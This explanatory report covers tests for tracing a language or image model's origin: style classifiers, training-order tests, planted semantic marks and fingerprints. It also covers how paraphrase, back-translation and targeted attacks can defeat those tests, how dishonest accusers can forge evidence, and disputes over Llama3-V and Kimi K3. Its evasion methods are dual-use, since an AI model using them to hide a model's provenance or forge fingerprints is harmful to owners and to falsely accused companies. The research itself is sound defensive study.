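Text often keeps traces of the model that wrote it, even after another program rewords or translates it. A classifier trained on rewritten text can pick the right model from a list of five about nine times in ten, but that falls well short of proving theft. The strictest test for released text puts a mathematical limit on false accusations, but its developers didn't try it on rewritten text. The ownership test with the best evidence of surviving a rewrite needs live access to the suspect model.

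### What takes the place of noise and blur

Light editing, such as stripping out the formatting or having a small language model replace a few words, is the closest text equivalent to a mild image edit. Paraphrasing changes the text more. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written text, describes it as rewriting that keeps the core meaning and varies the expression. In back-translation, a program translates the text into another language and back. Summarising is the harshest of these edits because it also removes content.

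Meaning can survive rewriting because a language offers many ways to say the same thing. "The committee rejected the plan because it cost too much" and "Citing the expense, the panel turned the proposal down" report the same event with hardly a word in common. A language model tends to produce some wordings more than others, and a classifier can learn these tendencies. A paraphrasing program has different tendencies, so its rewording can replace a word-level trace entirely, whereas noise added to an image only covers the trace up. Paraphrasing is less likely to change what the text says, including which points it makes and how much detail it gives.

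Rewriting text takes more computation than blurring an image because the thief has to run a second language model on every answer. This second model can be much weaker than the stolen one, since rewording an answer is easier than working it out. *DetectRL-X* built its paraphraser from Qwen-2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card. Customers may also accept an answer with nearly every word changed, so the thief has more freedom than with images. Code and exact quotations are exceptions, because small changes can ruin them.

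### Naming the model behind a text

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the closest text counterpart to the image classifiers. They gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the test responses, compared with 20% for guessing.

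Some of the clues are obvious, such as GPT-4o's frequent use of "certainly" and "overall" and Claude's frequent use of "according to" and "based on". The classifier was right about half the time after seeing only the first token of a response. Even a simple program that weighed single words and pairs of words reached 85.5% accuracy.

To find out where the traces are, Sun, Yin and colleagues altered the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version. They used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to paraphrase, translate and summarize the responses. They also ran the experiment on four smaller open models, testing both the instruction-trained versions and the base models, which have not had that training. The table shows accuracy in percent.

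| Version of the text | Five chat models | Four instruction-trained models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| Words also shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Only the formatting kept | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrased | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
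| Guessing | 20 | 25 | 25 |

A model leaves traces in more than one feature of its text. Shuffling the words destroys the sentences but keeps the vocabulary, and accuracy in identifying the source model stays near 89%. Accuracy is still almost 92% after translation into Chinese, which removes nearly all the English vocabulary.

Sun, Yin and colleagues conclude that the models also differ in what they say. Formatting could also explain the result, because a paraphrase of a bulleted list may well still be a bulleted list, and formatting alone gave 73% accuracy for the chat models. The results for the base models suggest that formatting isn't the only cause. These models mostly write plain text, so their formatting reveals little, yet the classifier identified the right one for 72% of paraphrases.

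Accuracy falls much further on summaries, to 58%, but that would still be useful in a batch. If all five models' summaries were about equally recognisable, the right model would get about 58 of every 100 labels and the other four would share 42.

Changing how a model samples its words seems to hide its origin much less than summarizing the text does. A classifier trained to distinguish texts that one model wrote under different sampling settings was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

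### What the rewriting results leave out

The classifier for paraphrased text was trained on paraphrased text, so the 91.4% shows that evidence remains after a paraphrase, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary responses would find it. An owner could prepare by paraphrasing the training samples with several programs, just as an owner can train an image classifier on blurred and compressed pictures. This would work best if the thief's program rewrites text in a similar way. GPT-4o mini is also old by now, and a thief could tell a newer model to reorganise an answer much more thoroughly.

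The same program rewrote all five models' responses, so its style could not help tell the models apart. In a real dispute, the thief may rewrite and honest companies may not, or the other way round. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) shows that this difference can affect the result of an attribution method that reads signatures in a language model's internal activity. The researchers first paraphrased only the marked text, then ran the test again with the human-written text paraphrased too. The method was less accurate in the second test, and they concluded that machine paraphrasing can cause it to misidentify where a text came from. A watermark that makes a model favour a secret set of words was largely unaffected.

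An honest company's text might also resemble the target's if the company polishes it with a language model. An owner should test the classifier on rewritten text from honest models before trusting its results.

None of the rewriting in *Idiosyncrasies* was meant to fool the classifier. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) distinguishes such rewriting from the kind it studies, which aims to make a text look like one chosen model wrote it. For images, changes aimed at a classifier did far more damage than ordinary edits, and there is little reason to expect text to be safer.

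### Why a good classifier is not yet an ownership test

A classifier that must choose among five models attributes every text to one of them, even text from a model it wasn't trained on. Sun, Yin and colleagues added Microsoft's Phi-4 as a sixth model, then left each model out of training in turn and classified its responses. The classifier trained without Grok attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT, and the one trained without DeepSeek attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's responses to Phi-4. Those figures could reflect training on another model's output or simply similar training data. Either way, an owner who treated them as confidence scores could easily accuse the wrong company.

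Whether the classifier would recognise a stolen model depends on what the thief did with it. Two of Sun, Yin and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model takes on the habits of the text it last trained on:

- They fine-tuned one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on responses from Llama and a second copy of it on responses from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time, although both had started with identical weights.
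- They fine-tuned two different base models on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. Accuracy in telling these apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to guessing.

This is encouraging for an owner who suspects extraction, because the thief's model learns directly from the target's responses. The researchers didn't test whether a classifier trained on the teacher would label the student's text as the teacher's, but it probably would.

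Physical theft looks harder to detect this way, because a thief who copies a base model and trains it on other conversations may change its style almost completely. A classifier distinguished the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from its instruction-trained version 96.8% of the time. Fine-tuning on new photographs hid stolen GANs for much the same reason. A classifier trained to find what a parent model and its descendants share might do better, but that would need a separate experiment.

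### Reading the order of the training data

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) look for traces of training order, rather than style, in a suspect model's text. Language models memorize recent training examples slightly better than older ones, much as a palimpsest, a reused parchment, shows its new writing more clearly than the erased text beneath. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an independently trained model should not reflect the owner's random order. If the suspect's text fits that order more closely than chance would explain, it must depend in some way on the owner's training run.

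One version of the test can query the suspect model. The other uses only text, without the prompts that produced it, and has two variants.

The first variant looks for copied phrases. The owner splits the training data into k batches in their original order and counts how many short runs of tokens, up to eight long, the suspect's text shares with each batch. If c with subscript j is the count for batch j, the test statistic is

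$$\phi=\rho\big((c_1,\dots,c_k),\,(1,\dots,k)\big)$$

where ρ is the rank correlation, which is positive if later batches tend to have more matches. The effect is tiny, so the test needs a great deal of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues put the requirement at several hundred thousand tokens, but their own table looks less favourable. It gives median p-values for text from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that had trained for 100,000 steps, and for later versions of the same model.

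| Extra training steps | 640,000 tokens | 1.28 million | 6.4 million | 19.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| 20,000 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| 43,000 | not given here | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

With 640,000 tokens of text, the test produced no convincing evidence even against the unmodified model. With 19.2 million tokens, roughly 14 million words, the evidence against the unmodified model was strong, but further training weakened it badly. Kuditipudi and colleagues consider this variant impractical for short texts such as social media posts, and suggest using it to estimate how much of the text on a whole platform comes from a model. It also works less well when the suspect model generates text at a low temperature, a setting that makes its word choices more predictable and its texts more alike.

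The second variant needs far less text but much more computing. The owner goes back to a saved version of the model from shortly before the end of training and repeats the last stretch several times, shuffling the remaining data differently each time. This produces near-twins of the target that differ only in the order of their final data. The owner then compares how probable the suspect's text is under each model:

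$$z=\frac{\ell_0-\bar{\ell}}{s}$$

Here ℓ₀ is the average log-probability of the text under the target, and the mean and standard deviation s come from the near-twins. A high z means the text fits the target better than it fits models with almost the same training.

For very small models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training was enough to get p-values below 0.001 from 320 tokens, about a page of text. But even with 32,000 tokens, the test lost its power once the suspect model had been trained further on 1% as many documents as the original training run used.

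Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried the second variant on OLMo 2, a family of open language models whose developers had published three versions with differently shuffled final data. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the test gave a median p-value of 0.0014 with 640 tokens. That figure is probably far too low, because the standard deviation was estimated from only two of these versions. If the log-probabilities follow a bell curve, a z-score that high would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

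### How firm is the limit on false accusations?

The guarantee behind the test is simple. Suppose the owner calculates the statistic φ for the true order and for m random reorderings. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{j:\phi_j\ge\phi\}}{m+1}$$

If the suspect's text is independent of the owner's training run, the true order is effectively another random order, equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1. The chance of a p-value of 0.001 or less is therefore at most 0.001. This holds whatever the training data contains, and the owner doesn't need independently trained models for comparison.

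The phrase-matching variant can use this guarantee directly, because it can reorder the batches without retraining, which takes almost no compute. In the retraining variant, each reordering requires training another near-twin. With two near-twins, the exact method can't give a p-value below one in three, and a p-value of 0.001 would require 999 of them. The published p-values for this variant instead assume that z follows a normal distribution. Kuditipudi and colleagues checked this assumption on the small story models and found that it gave conservative p-values.

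The guarantee still holds after rewriting as long as the rewriting program is also independent of the owner's model. An honest company can then paraphrase or translate its text as much as it likes without raising its risk of a false accusation. None of the classifiers has this guarantee. If the company uses the owner's model to do the rewriting, however, its text depends on the owner's training run, and a positive result would correctly link the text to the owner's model but wrongly implicate the company's own model.

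Kuditipudi and colleagues varied the sampling settings and the amount of further training, but report no test on paraphrased or translated text. Both variants seem likely to miss thefts after such rewriting. The first counts runs of tokens, which a paraphrase breaks up. The second relies on slight differences in how probable the exact wording is, and after a paraphrase most of that wording is the paraphraser's. Some trace might survive in the content, but it would be weaker than the original signal, which is already faint.

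### A mark that survives back-translation

An owner can plant a mark in advance in the part of the text that rewriting is supposed to preserve. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Shape of Ownership* with a method called PROSE. They choose a subject, such as mathematics word problems, and train the model to arrange the meaning of its final sentence in one of a few secret ways. "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42" and "The result comes to 42 after the values are added" count as the same arrangement because both link a calculation to a result in the same way, regardless of the wording or the number.

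To check a suspect model, the owner sends it 100 new questions on the subject and counts the answers that match a secret pattern. The threshold is

$$\left\lceil Mp_0+\sqrt{\frac{M}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}}\,\right\rceil$$

where M is the number of questions, p₀ is a cautious estimate of how often an unmarked model matches by accident, and α is the acceptable rate of false accusations. None of the 100 mathematics answers from any unmarked model matched, which allows a p₀ of about 3%. With α at one in 1,000, the threshold is 22 matches.

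Sun, Chen and colleagues then had another language model translate every answer into French and back into English. The table shows matches per 100 answers for three marked models.

| Marked model | Mathematics, unaltered | Mathematics, back-translated | Medicine, unaltered | Medicine, back-translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98 | 90 | 94 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 79 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96 | 80 | 94 | 81 |

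Every score is far above the threshold of 22. That threshold is too low for medicine, where unmarked models matched 6 to 10 times in 100, but recalculating it from those match rates raises it to only about 35.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also applied back-translation to five rival methods, testing each with its own questions on models that carried its mark. Two methods that look for an exact secret reply found no matches. A third, which needs two correct replies out of ten, and a fourth, a watermark based on word choice, each failed on one of the three models. The fifth, which plants a response to a particular relation between successive messages in a conversation, kept every match.

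PROSE also carried over to models trained on the marked model's answers. The new model matched 57% of the time when only 50 of its 1,000 training examples were mathematics questions, and never when none were.

Back-translation is a fairly mild attack on this kind of mark, because translators try to keep the relations between the parts of a sentence. Sun, Chen and colleagues didn't test paraphrasing or summarising the answers. They also assume that the thief doesn't know the secret patterns, and warn that a thief who worked out some of them could design better filters or rewrites. Even without knowing the patterns, a thief who guessed that the final sentence mattered could replace it with the bare answer.

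### Tests that compare answers to chosen prompts

Other tests with live access need no planted mark. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same T prompts to the suspect g and the possible parent f, and calculate how often both give the same next token:

$$\mu=\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_j)=g(x_j)\big]$$

The test also measures agreement with a set of unrelated models, and reports a match only if the agreement with f is significantly higher than with any of them. On collections totalling more than 600 models, with 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models.

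Using more prompts identified more derived models but also produced more false matches, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. In an example from Kuditipudi and colleagues, two Pythia models from separate training runs on nearly the same data agreed on 79.8% of prompts, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tuned descendant on only 77.1%.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use multiple-choice questions instead. They choose 40 questions to which the source model confidently gives the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model rarely does. They ask the suspect model each question with the options in four different orders. Across 770 pairs of models, *Stemma* detected 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones.

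They also retested the method of Nikolić and colleagues on these pairs, and it did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.556. The main problem seems to have been the prompt format. Many suspect models received the prompts inside a chat template, the standard text that a chat service wraps around a user's message, while the pretrained source models received them without one. When every model received the prompts without a template, the AUC rose to 0.988, above Stemma's 0.965.

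Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang, Safronov and Martin checked whether their test still works after the suspect model's replies are rewritten. Nikolić and colleagues compare only the first token of each reply, which a paraphrase could easily change. Stemma, the test by Zhang, Safronov and Martin, should be more reliable, because a rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps the chosen option. But Stemma draws most of its questions from a public collection, so a thief could recognise them and change the answers. Nikolić and colleagues evaluated their test mainly against people who weren't trying to evade it, and Zhang, Safronov and Martin considered only such people.

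A thief who tries to evade ownership tests can be very effective. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that target the weaknesses of ten fingerprinting methods for language models. The attacks completely defeated all ten while keeping the models useful to customers. Some newer methods assume that the thief will interfere. *iSeal* (2025), for example, assumes that the thief controls the model's replies, and accepts a similar reply instead of requiring an exact match.

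### Could these tests work on text that is already public?

The comparison tests need live access to the rival's model because they rely on replies to prompts the owner chooses. PROSE might work without it, because its detector checks only the final sentence of an answer. An owner could gather worked solutions that the rival has published and count the matches. The owner would first have to measure how often other companies' published solutions match by accident, since the current threshold is based on three unmarked models' answers to a fixed set of questions. The owner would also need to have marked the model before the theft.

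When a model is unmarked and only its released text is available, no test has been shown both to survive rewriting and to rule out coincidence. The style classifiers can find a model's traces after rewriting, but they have not been shown to distinguish a stolen model from an honest one that writes in a similar way. The training-order test can rule out coincidence, but it may need millions of words or retraining that takes a lot of compute, and nobody has shown that it survives paraphrasing. A first trial of this would take little compute, because the small story models have about 3 million parameters and train in minutes. Researchers could paraphrase their output and run the retraining variant again.

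## What does a test result prove in an ownership dispute?

A positive result from a sample-based ownership test shows that the suspect model's samples resemble the target's in whatever way the test measures. One can infer from this that the suspect model derives from the target, but the strength of that inference depends on how often honest models also test positive. The test doesn't address whether the rival took the model unlawfully. A negative result proves little if the rival could have altered the samples.

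### From resemblance to theft

A rival's samples can resemble the target's for innocent reasons, such as shared training data. The samples also may not come from the rival's own model, because a service can pass its customers' requests to the target and present the answers as its own. A test would then be correct to link the samples to the target, but the result would not be evidence about the rival's model.

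Showing that one model was derived from another doesn't settle the legal question either. An open licence may allow anyone to build on the original. The law on distillation is unclear, according to The Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?* (2026). Some legal scholars think distillation could violate the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets, but US courts have not ruled on this. Copyright law may not apply, because distillation copies a system's general behaviour rather than its exact text.

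Contracts may matter more. OpenAI's services agreement generally prohibits customers from using its outputs to develop competing models (IBTimes UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, 2026). To prove a breach, OpenAI would have to show who held the accounts, which samples from the rival's model can't establish, and what the account holders did with the outputs.

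### The same photographs, a different random start

An honestly developed model is hardest to distinguish from a stolen one when it shares the target's architecture and training data and differs only in its random starting point. Something close to this could easily happen, because many developers train on the same public datasets. GAN-Guards correctly classified such a model as not stolen, while the logo test by Ong and colleagues and the hidden-string test by Yu and colleagues both classified it as stolen. Hu and Pang conclude that these two tests harm honest companies, since a new random start doesn't change an embedded mark.

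A good objection to this comparison is that a planted mark is bound to reappear if the honest party trains with it, which seems to have happened here. The honest model trained on separate photographs had an FID of 17.84 in the comparisons for all three tests. The same-photograph model had an FID of 17.15 for GAN-Guards, 20.63 for the logo test and 29.13 for the hidden string, so each test must have used a different same-photograph model. The two higher figures presumably reflect a loss of image quality from training with the mark.

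This case is unrealistic for the logo, because a company that merely downloads the same photographs would not train its generator to draw the owner's logo. It is more realistic for the hidden string, which is in the photographs themselves. If the owner publishes or licenses the marked collection, every model trained on it may carry the string. The test then shows that somebody used the pictures, perhaps with permission, but not that they copied the model. A fairer trial would run both tests on a model trained independently on the original, unmarked photographs.

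Some tests flag independently trained models as stolen even without a planted mark. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines dataset inference, which looks for signs that an image classifier learned from the owner's training data. On CIFAR-10, the highest score among independently trained classifiers was 90%, while the lowest score among classifiers derived from the owner's was 73%. Any threshold low enough to catch all the derived models would therefore also have flagged at least one independent model. This is probably because classifiers learn much the same things from two collections of the same kind of picture.

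### How much do eight honest models prove?

Hu and Pang tested GAN-Guards on two honest models for each of four target models, and it cleared all eight. Suppose the test would accuse a share f of honest models in general. The chance that it clears n of them in a row is (1 − f) to the power of n. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

A test that wrongly flags about 31% of honest companies' models would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none in a trial of eight.

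| Honest models tested, all cleared | Upper bound on the false accusation rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The true rate may be far below 31%, but eight models can't establish that, however many images each one supplies.

The formula also assumes that the eight verdicts are independent and that the models are a random sample of those an owner might accuse. Neither assumption fully holds. The same classifier tested both honest models in each pair, so a lucky classifier would count twice. One of the honest models may also appear twice, since the FID of 17.84 recurs in the experiment with a StyleGAN target. None of the honest models had trained on another company's generated images, though real suspects may well have.

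However, Hu and Pang chose honest models very similar to the target. An ordinary rival with different data and a different architecture may be easier to clear. The 31% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a real dispute, and a court should probably treat it as a reminder of how little testing there has been. The training-order test for text by Kuditipudi and colleagues avoids this problem because its limit on false accusations comes from the random order of the owner's data.

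### What a result does to the odds

The probability that an accused company is innocent depends on how likely theft seemed before the test as well as on the test's error rate, so knowing the error rate is not enough to calculate it.

Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a suspect model derives from the target, and that the test flags 95% of derived models and 5% of independent ones. Out of 1,000 such suspects, 100 would be derived and 900 independent. The test would flag 95 derived models and 45 independent ones, so 68% of the flagged models would be derived. It would clear 5 derived models and 855 independent ones, so only 0.6% of the cleared models would be derived.

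In general, with a prior probability π, a detection rate d and a false accusation rate f, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{derived}\mid +)=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

$$P(\text{derived}\mid -)=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

If half of all thieves alter their samples well enough to always evade the test, the detection rate falls to 47.5%. The table shows how this changes the answer, and what happens if the false accusation rate is really 31%.

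| Situation | Derived, after a positive result | Derived, after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| No thief alters the samples, f = 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Half of thieves escape, f = 5% | 51% | 5.8% |
| No thief alters the samples, f = 31% | 25% | 0.8% |
| Half of thieves escape, f = 31% | 15% | 7.8% |

Obfuscation weakens a negative result more than a positive one. Without obfuscation, a negative result almost clears the suspect. If half of thieves can evade the test, a negative result lowers the probability of theft only from 10% to 5.8%. If the test flagged derived models no more often than honest ones, a negative result would leave the probability at 10%. An owner can't rule this out, because fine-tuning alone made GAN-Guards miss every stolen model in Hu and Pang's trials.

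Other evidence can matter as much as the test. If the probability of derivation were already 50% based on account records, a positive result in the first situation would raise it to 95%, while a negative result in the second would lower it only to 36%.

### When the accuser cheats

The calculation assumes that the owner runs the test honestly. Liu and colleagues studied what happens when the owner doesn't, in tests for image classifiers. In these tests, the accuser gives a judge a set of pictures and the expected answers, which in theory only the accuser's model and models derived from it should give. The judge sends the pictures to the suspect model and upholds the claim if enough answers match.

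A dishonest accuser can submit pictures altered to mislead almost any model trained for the same task. An independent model then gives the answers the accuser expects and looks stolen. The accuser needs no access to the suspect model, only data similar to its training data.

The researchers tried false ownership claims against six tests. They set each test's threshold at the average score of a mix of independent and derived models, and every false claim succeeded. One target was Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service. In five of the tests, Rekognition gave the answers the accuser expected on about 68% of 100 face pictures, above thresholds that ranged from 3% to 56%. In another experiment, the accuser successfully claimed a model that was right on 86% of images, even though the accuser's own model was right on only 75%.

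Sample-based tests share the weakness behind this attack, although the attack itself doesn't carry over directly because the owner sends the suspect model no specially prepared inputs. With GAN-Guards, the owner trains the classifier and keeps it secret, chooses the honest model for comparison and sets the threshold. An owner who already had the rival's images could adjust any of these until the test gave the desired verdict, and the rival could not check.

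### Commitments and a neutral judge

A cryptographic commitment limits this freedom. The owner calculates a short code from the model and the test files and publishes it with a trusted timestamp. The code doesn't reveal the files, but the owner can't change them later without producing a mismatch. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* assumes that the owner deposits the secret fingerprints with a trusted third party before releasing the model. If a thief later also claims the model, the earlier timestamp has priority.

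A timestamp alone does not stop false claims. All the false claims in Liu and colleagues' main experiments met the timestamp requirement, because misleading pictures can also fool models trained after the pictures were made. The judge also has to check the evidence, for example by training several independent models and running the accuser's test on them. If all of them test as stolen, the judge rejects the claim.

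This check works only with the timestamp. Without one, the accuser could wait for the suspect model to appear and then tailor the evidence to it, so that the judge's models would pass. An accuser might also learn to evade the check by repeatedly querying the judge's models. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how many disputes an accuser can bring or making them more expensive.

Alternatively, the judge can generate the test material. This would suit SPRINT, where the secret key is chosen after the rival has published its pictures. That timing protects the test against the thief, but it also lets a dishonest owner try many keys. If each key had an independent 5% chance of wrongly matching an honest rival, an owner who tried 20 keys would find at least one match 64% of the time. If the judge draws one key at random after publication, the owner can't try many keys and the test is still protected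 against the thief. The same odds apply to an owner who tests 20 honest rivals and reports only the match.

For GAN-Guards, a judge could hold the classifier in confidence and run it on honest models the judge chooses. This would keep the classifier from a thief and give the accused some assurance that it works. But the judge would need enough honest models to make the check meaningful, and training them is expensive.

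### Forged samples

A properly registered test can still implicate an innocent company if someone has tampered with the samples. The University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection methods vulnerable to attack* warns of a similar risk. In an ownership dispute, an accuser or a third party could alter an innocent company's pictures until they resemble the target model's, then submit them as evidence.

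Commitments don't prevent this, because the fraud is in the samples. The judge should collect them directly from the suspect's service, ideally through several accounts, and keep the original files. Pictures from social media are much weaker evidence, since anyone could have altered them.

A strong reply for an innocent company is to let the judge generate fresh samples from its model under supervision. This rules out both forgery by the accuser and alteration by the company's server, though the judge would still need some assurance that this is the model customers use. A refusal doesn't prove guilt, because a company may have good commercial reasons to keep outsiders away from its model.

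### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In 2024, a team that included two Stanford undergraduates released Llama3-V, a language model that can interpret images. Other developers soon noticed similarities to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-source model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face published the evidence in *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, and the MiniCPM team replied with its own findings.

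Llama3-V and MiniCPM had the same model structure and nearly the same code, with different variable names. Llama3-V also used special tokens that the MiniCPM team had newly defined. After some renaming, Llama3-V's weights ran correctly in MiniCPM's software.

The MiniCPM team then compared several models on about 1,000 images of ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo. It had trained its own model to read them using unpublished scans. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer for 87% of the images, while the other pairs of models had no matching answers. MiniCPM made 194 mistakes and Llama3-V made 236, and both were wrong on 182 images.

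If the mistakes had been independent, both models would have misread only about 46 of the same images. Some characters are probably hard for any model, so shared failures are weaker evidence of copying than this suggests. But the figures imply that the two models gave the same wrong answer on roughly 120 images, which is much harder to explain by difficulty alone. The data was also private, which rules out the innocent explanation that both teams had trained on the same public collection. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that the team that created the data had spent months scanning and labelling the characters by hand.

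The evidence came from code, downloadable weights and answers to questions the accusers chose, and released samples played almost no part. A collection of Llama3-V's ordinary outputs would have been far less useful, since few users would have asked it to read bamboo characters.

According to the accusers, the Llama3-V team first said it had taken the tokenizer from an earlier MiniCPM model, but the files didn't match. The team also deleted a question about the similarities from its project page. Zhu and Zhao (2024) report in *Stanford students apologize for copying Chinese-developed open source AI model* that two members, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, then apologised for not "doing the full diligence to verify" the work's novelty.

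The evidence that the two students' model was derived from MiniCPM was very strong, but MiniCPM was openly available, so this wasn't theft of a secret model. According to Inside Higher Ed, the students admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers.

### Kimi K3 and Claude

The dispute over Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is much less settled. White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). Kratsios gave no specific evidence, according to Dir.bg's *Разследване*. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" from American models in Chinese ones, but the Treasury did not explain what these were.

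The public evidence from K3's outputs was that the model sometimes called itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* (2026) describes a widely shared screenshot and a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

The analysis makes it unlikely that the screenshot was a fake or a one-off. It suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude, but it doesn't show how the text got there. Moonshot could have collected it through fraudulent accounts, or it could have come from conversations other people posted online. The name also doesn't show which version of Claude wrote the text.

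This last gap matters because the accusation was about Fable. The AI researcher Braden Hancock argued that Fable had been public only since 1 July, which left too little time to generate the data, train a model and release it about two weeks later. Dir.bg adds that earlier Claude models could still have contributed. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence.

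In September, Anthropic published a different kind of evidence, from its own account records. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* (2026) summarises the report. Anthropic said Moonshot had used 5,380 fake accounts, secretly forwarded requests from Kimi's users to Claude, and presented the answers as Kimi's own. One batch contained almost 300,000 requests. Anthropic concluded that Moonshot had also used the answers to train Kimi.

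Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. China's commerce ministry had earlier said such accusations against Chinese companies had no factual or legal basis.

Account records can show that Moonshot received Claude's answers, which no test on samples could establish. They are weaker evidence of what Moonshot did with the answers afterwards. Testing samples could help to show that, but the forwarding makes the results easy to misread. If Anthropic's account is right, a test on answers from Kimi's public service could have found strong traces of Claude only because Claude had written them. Since K3 is an open model, an examiner can avoid this problem by running it on a separate computer and testing its answers there.
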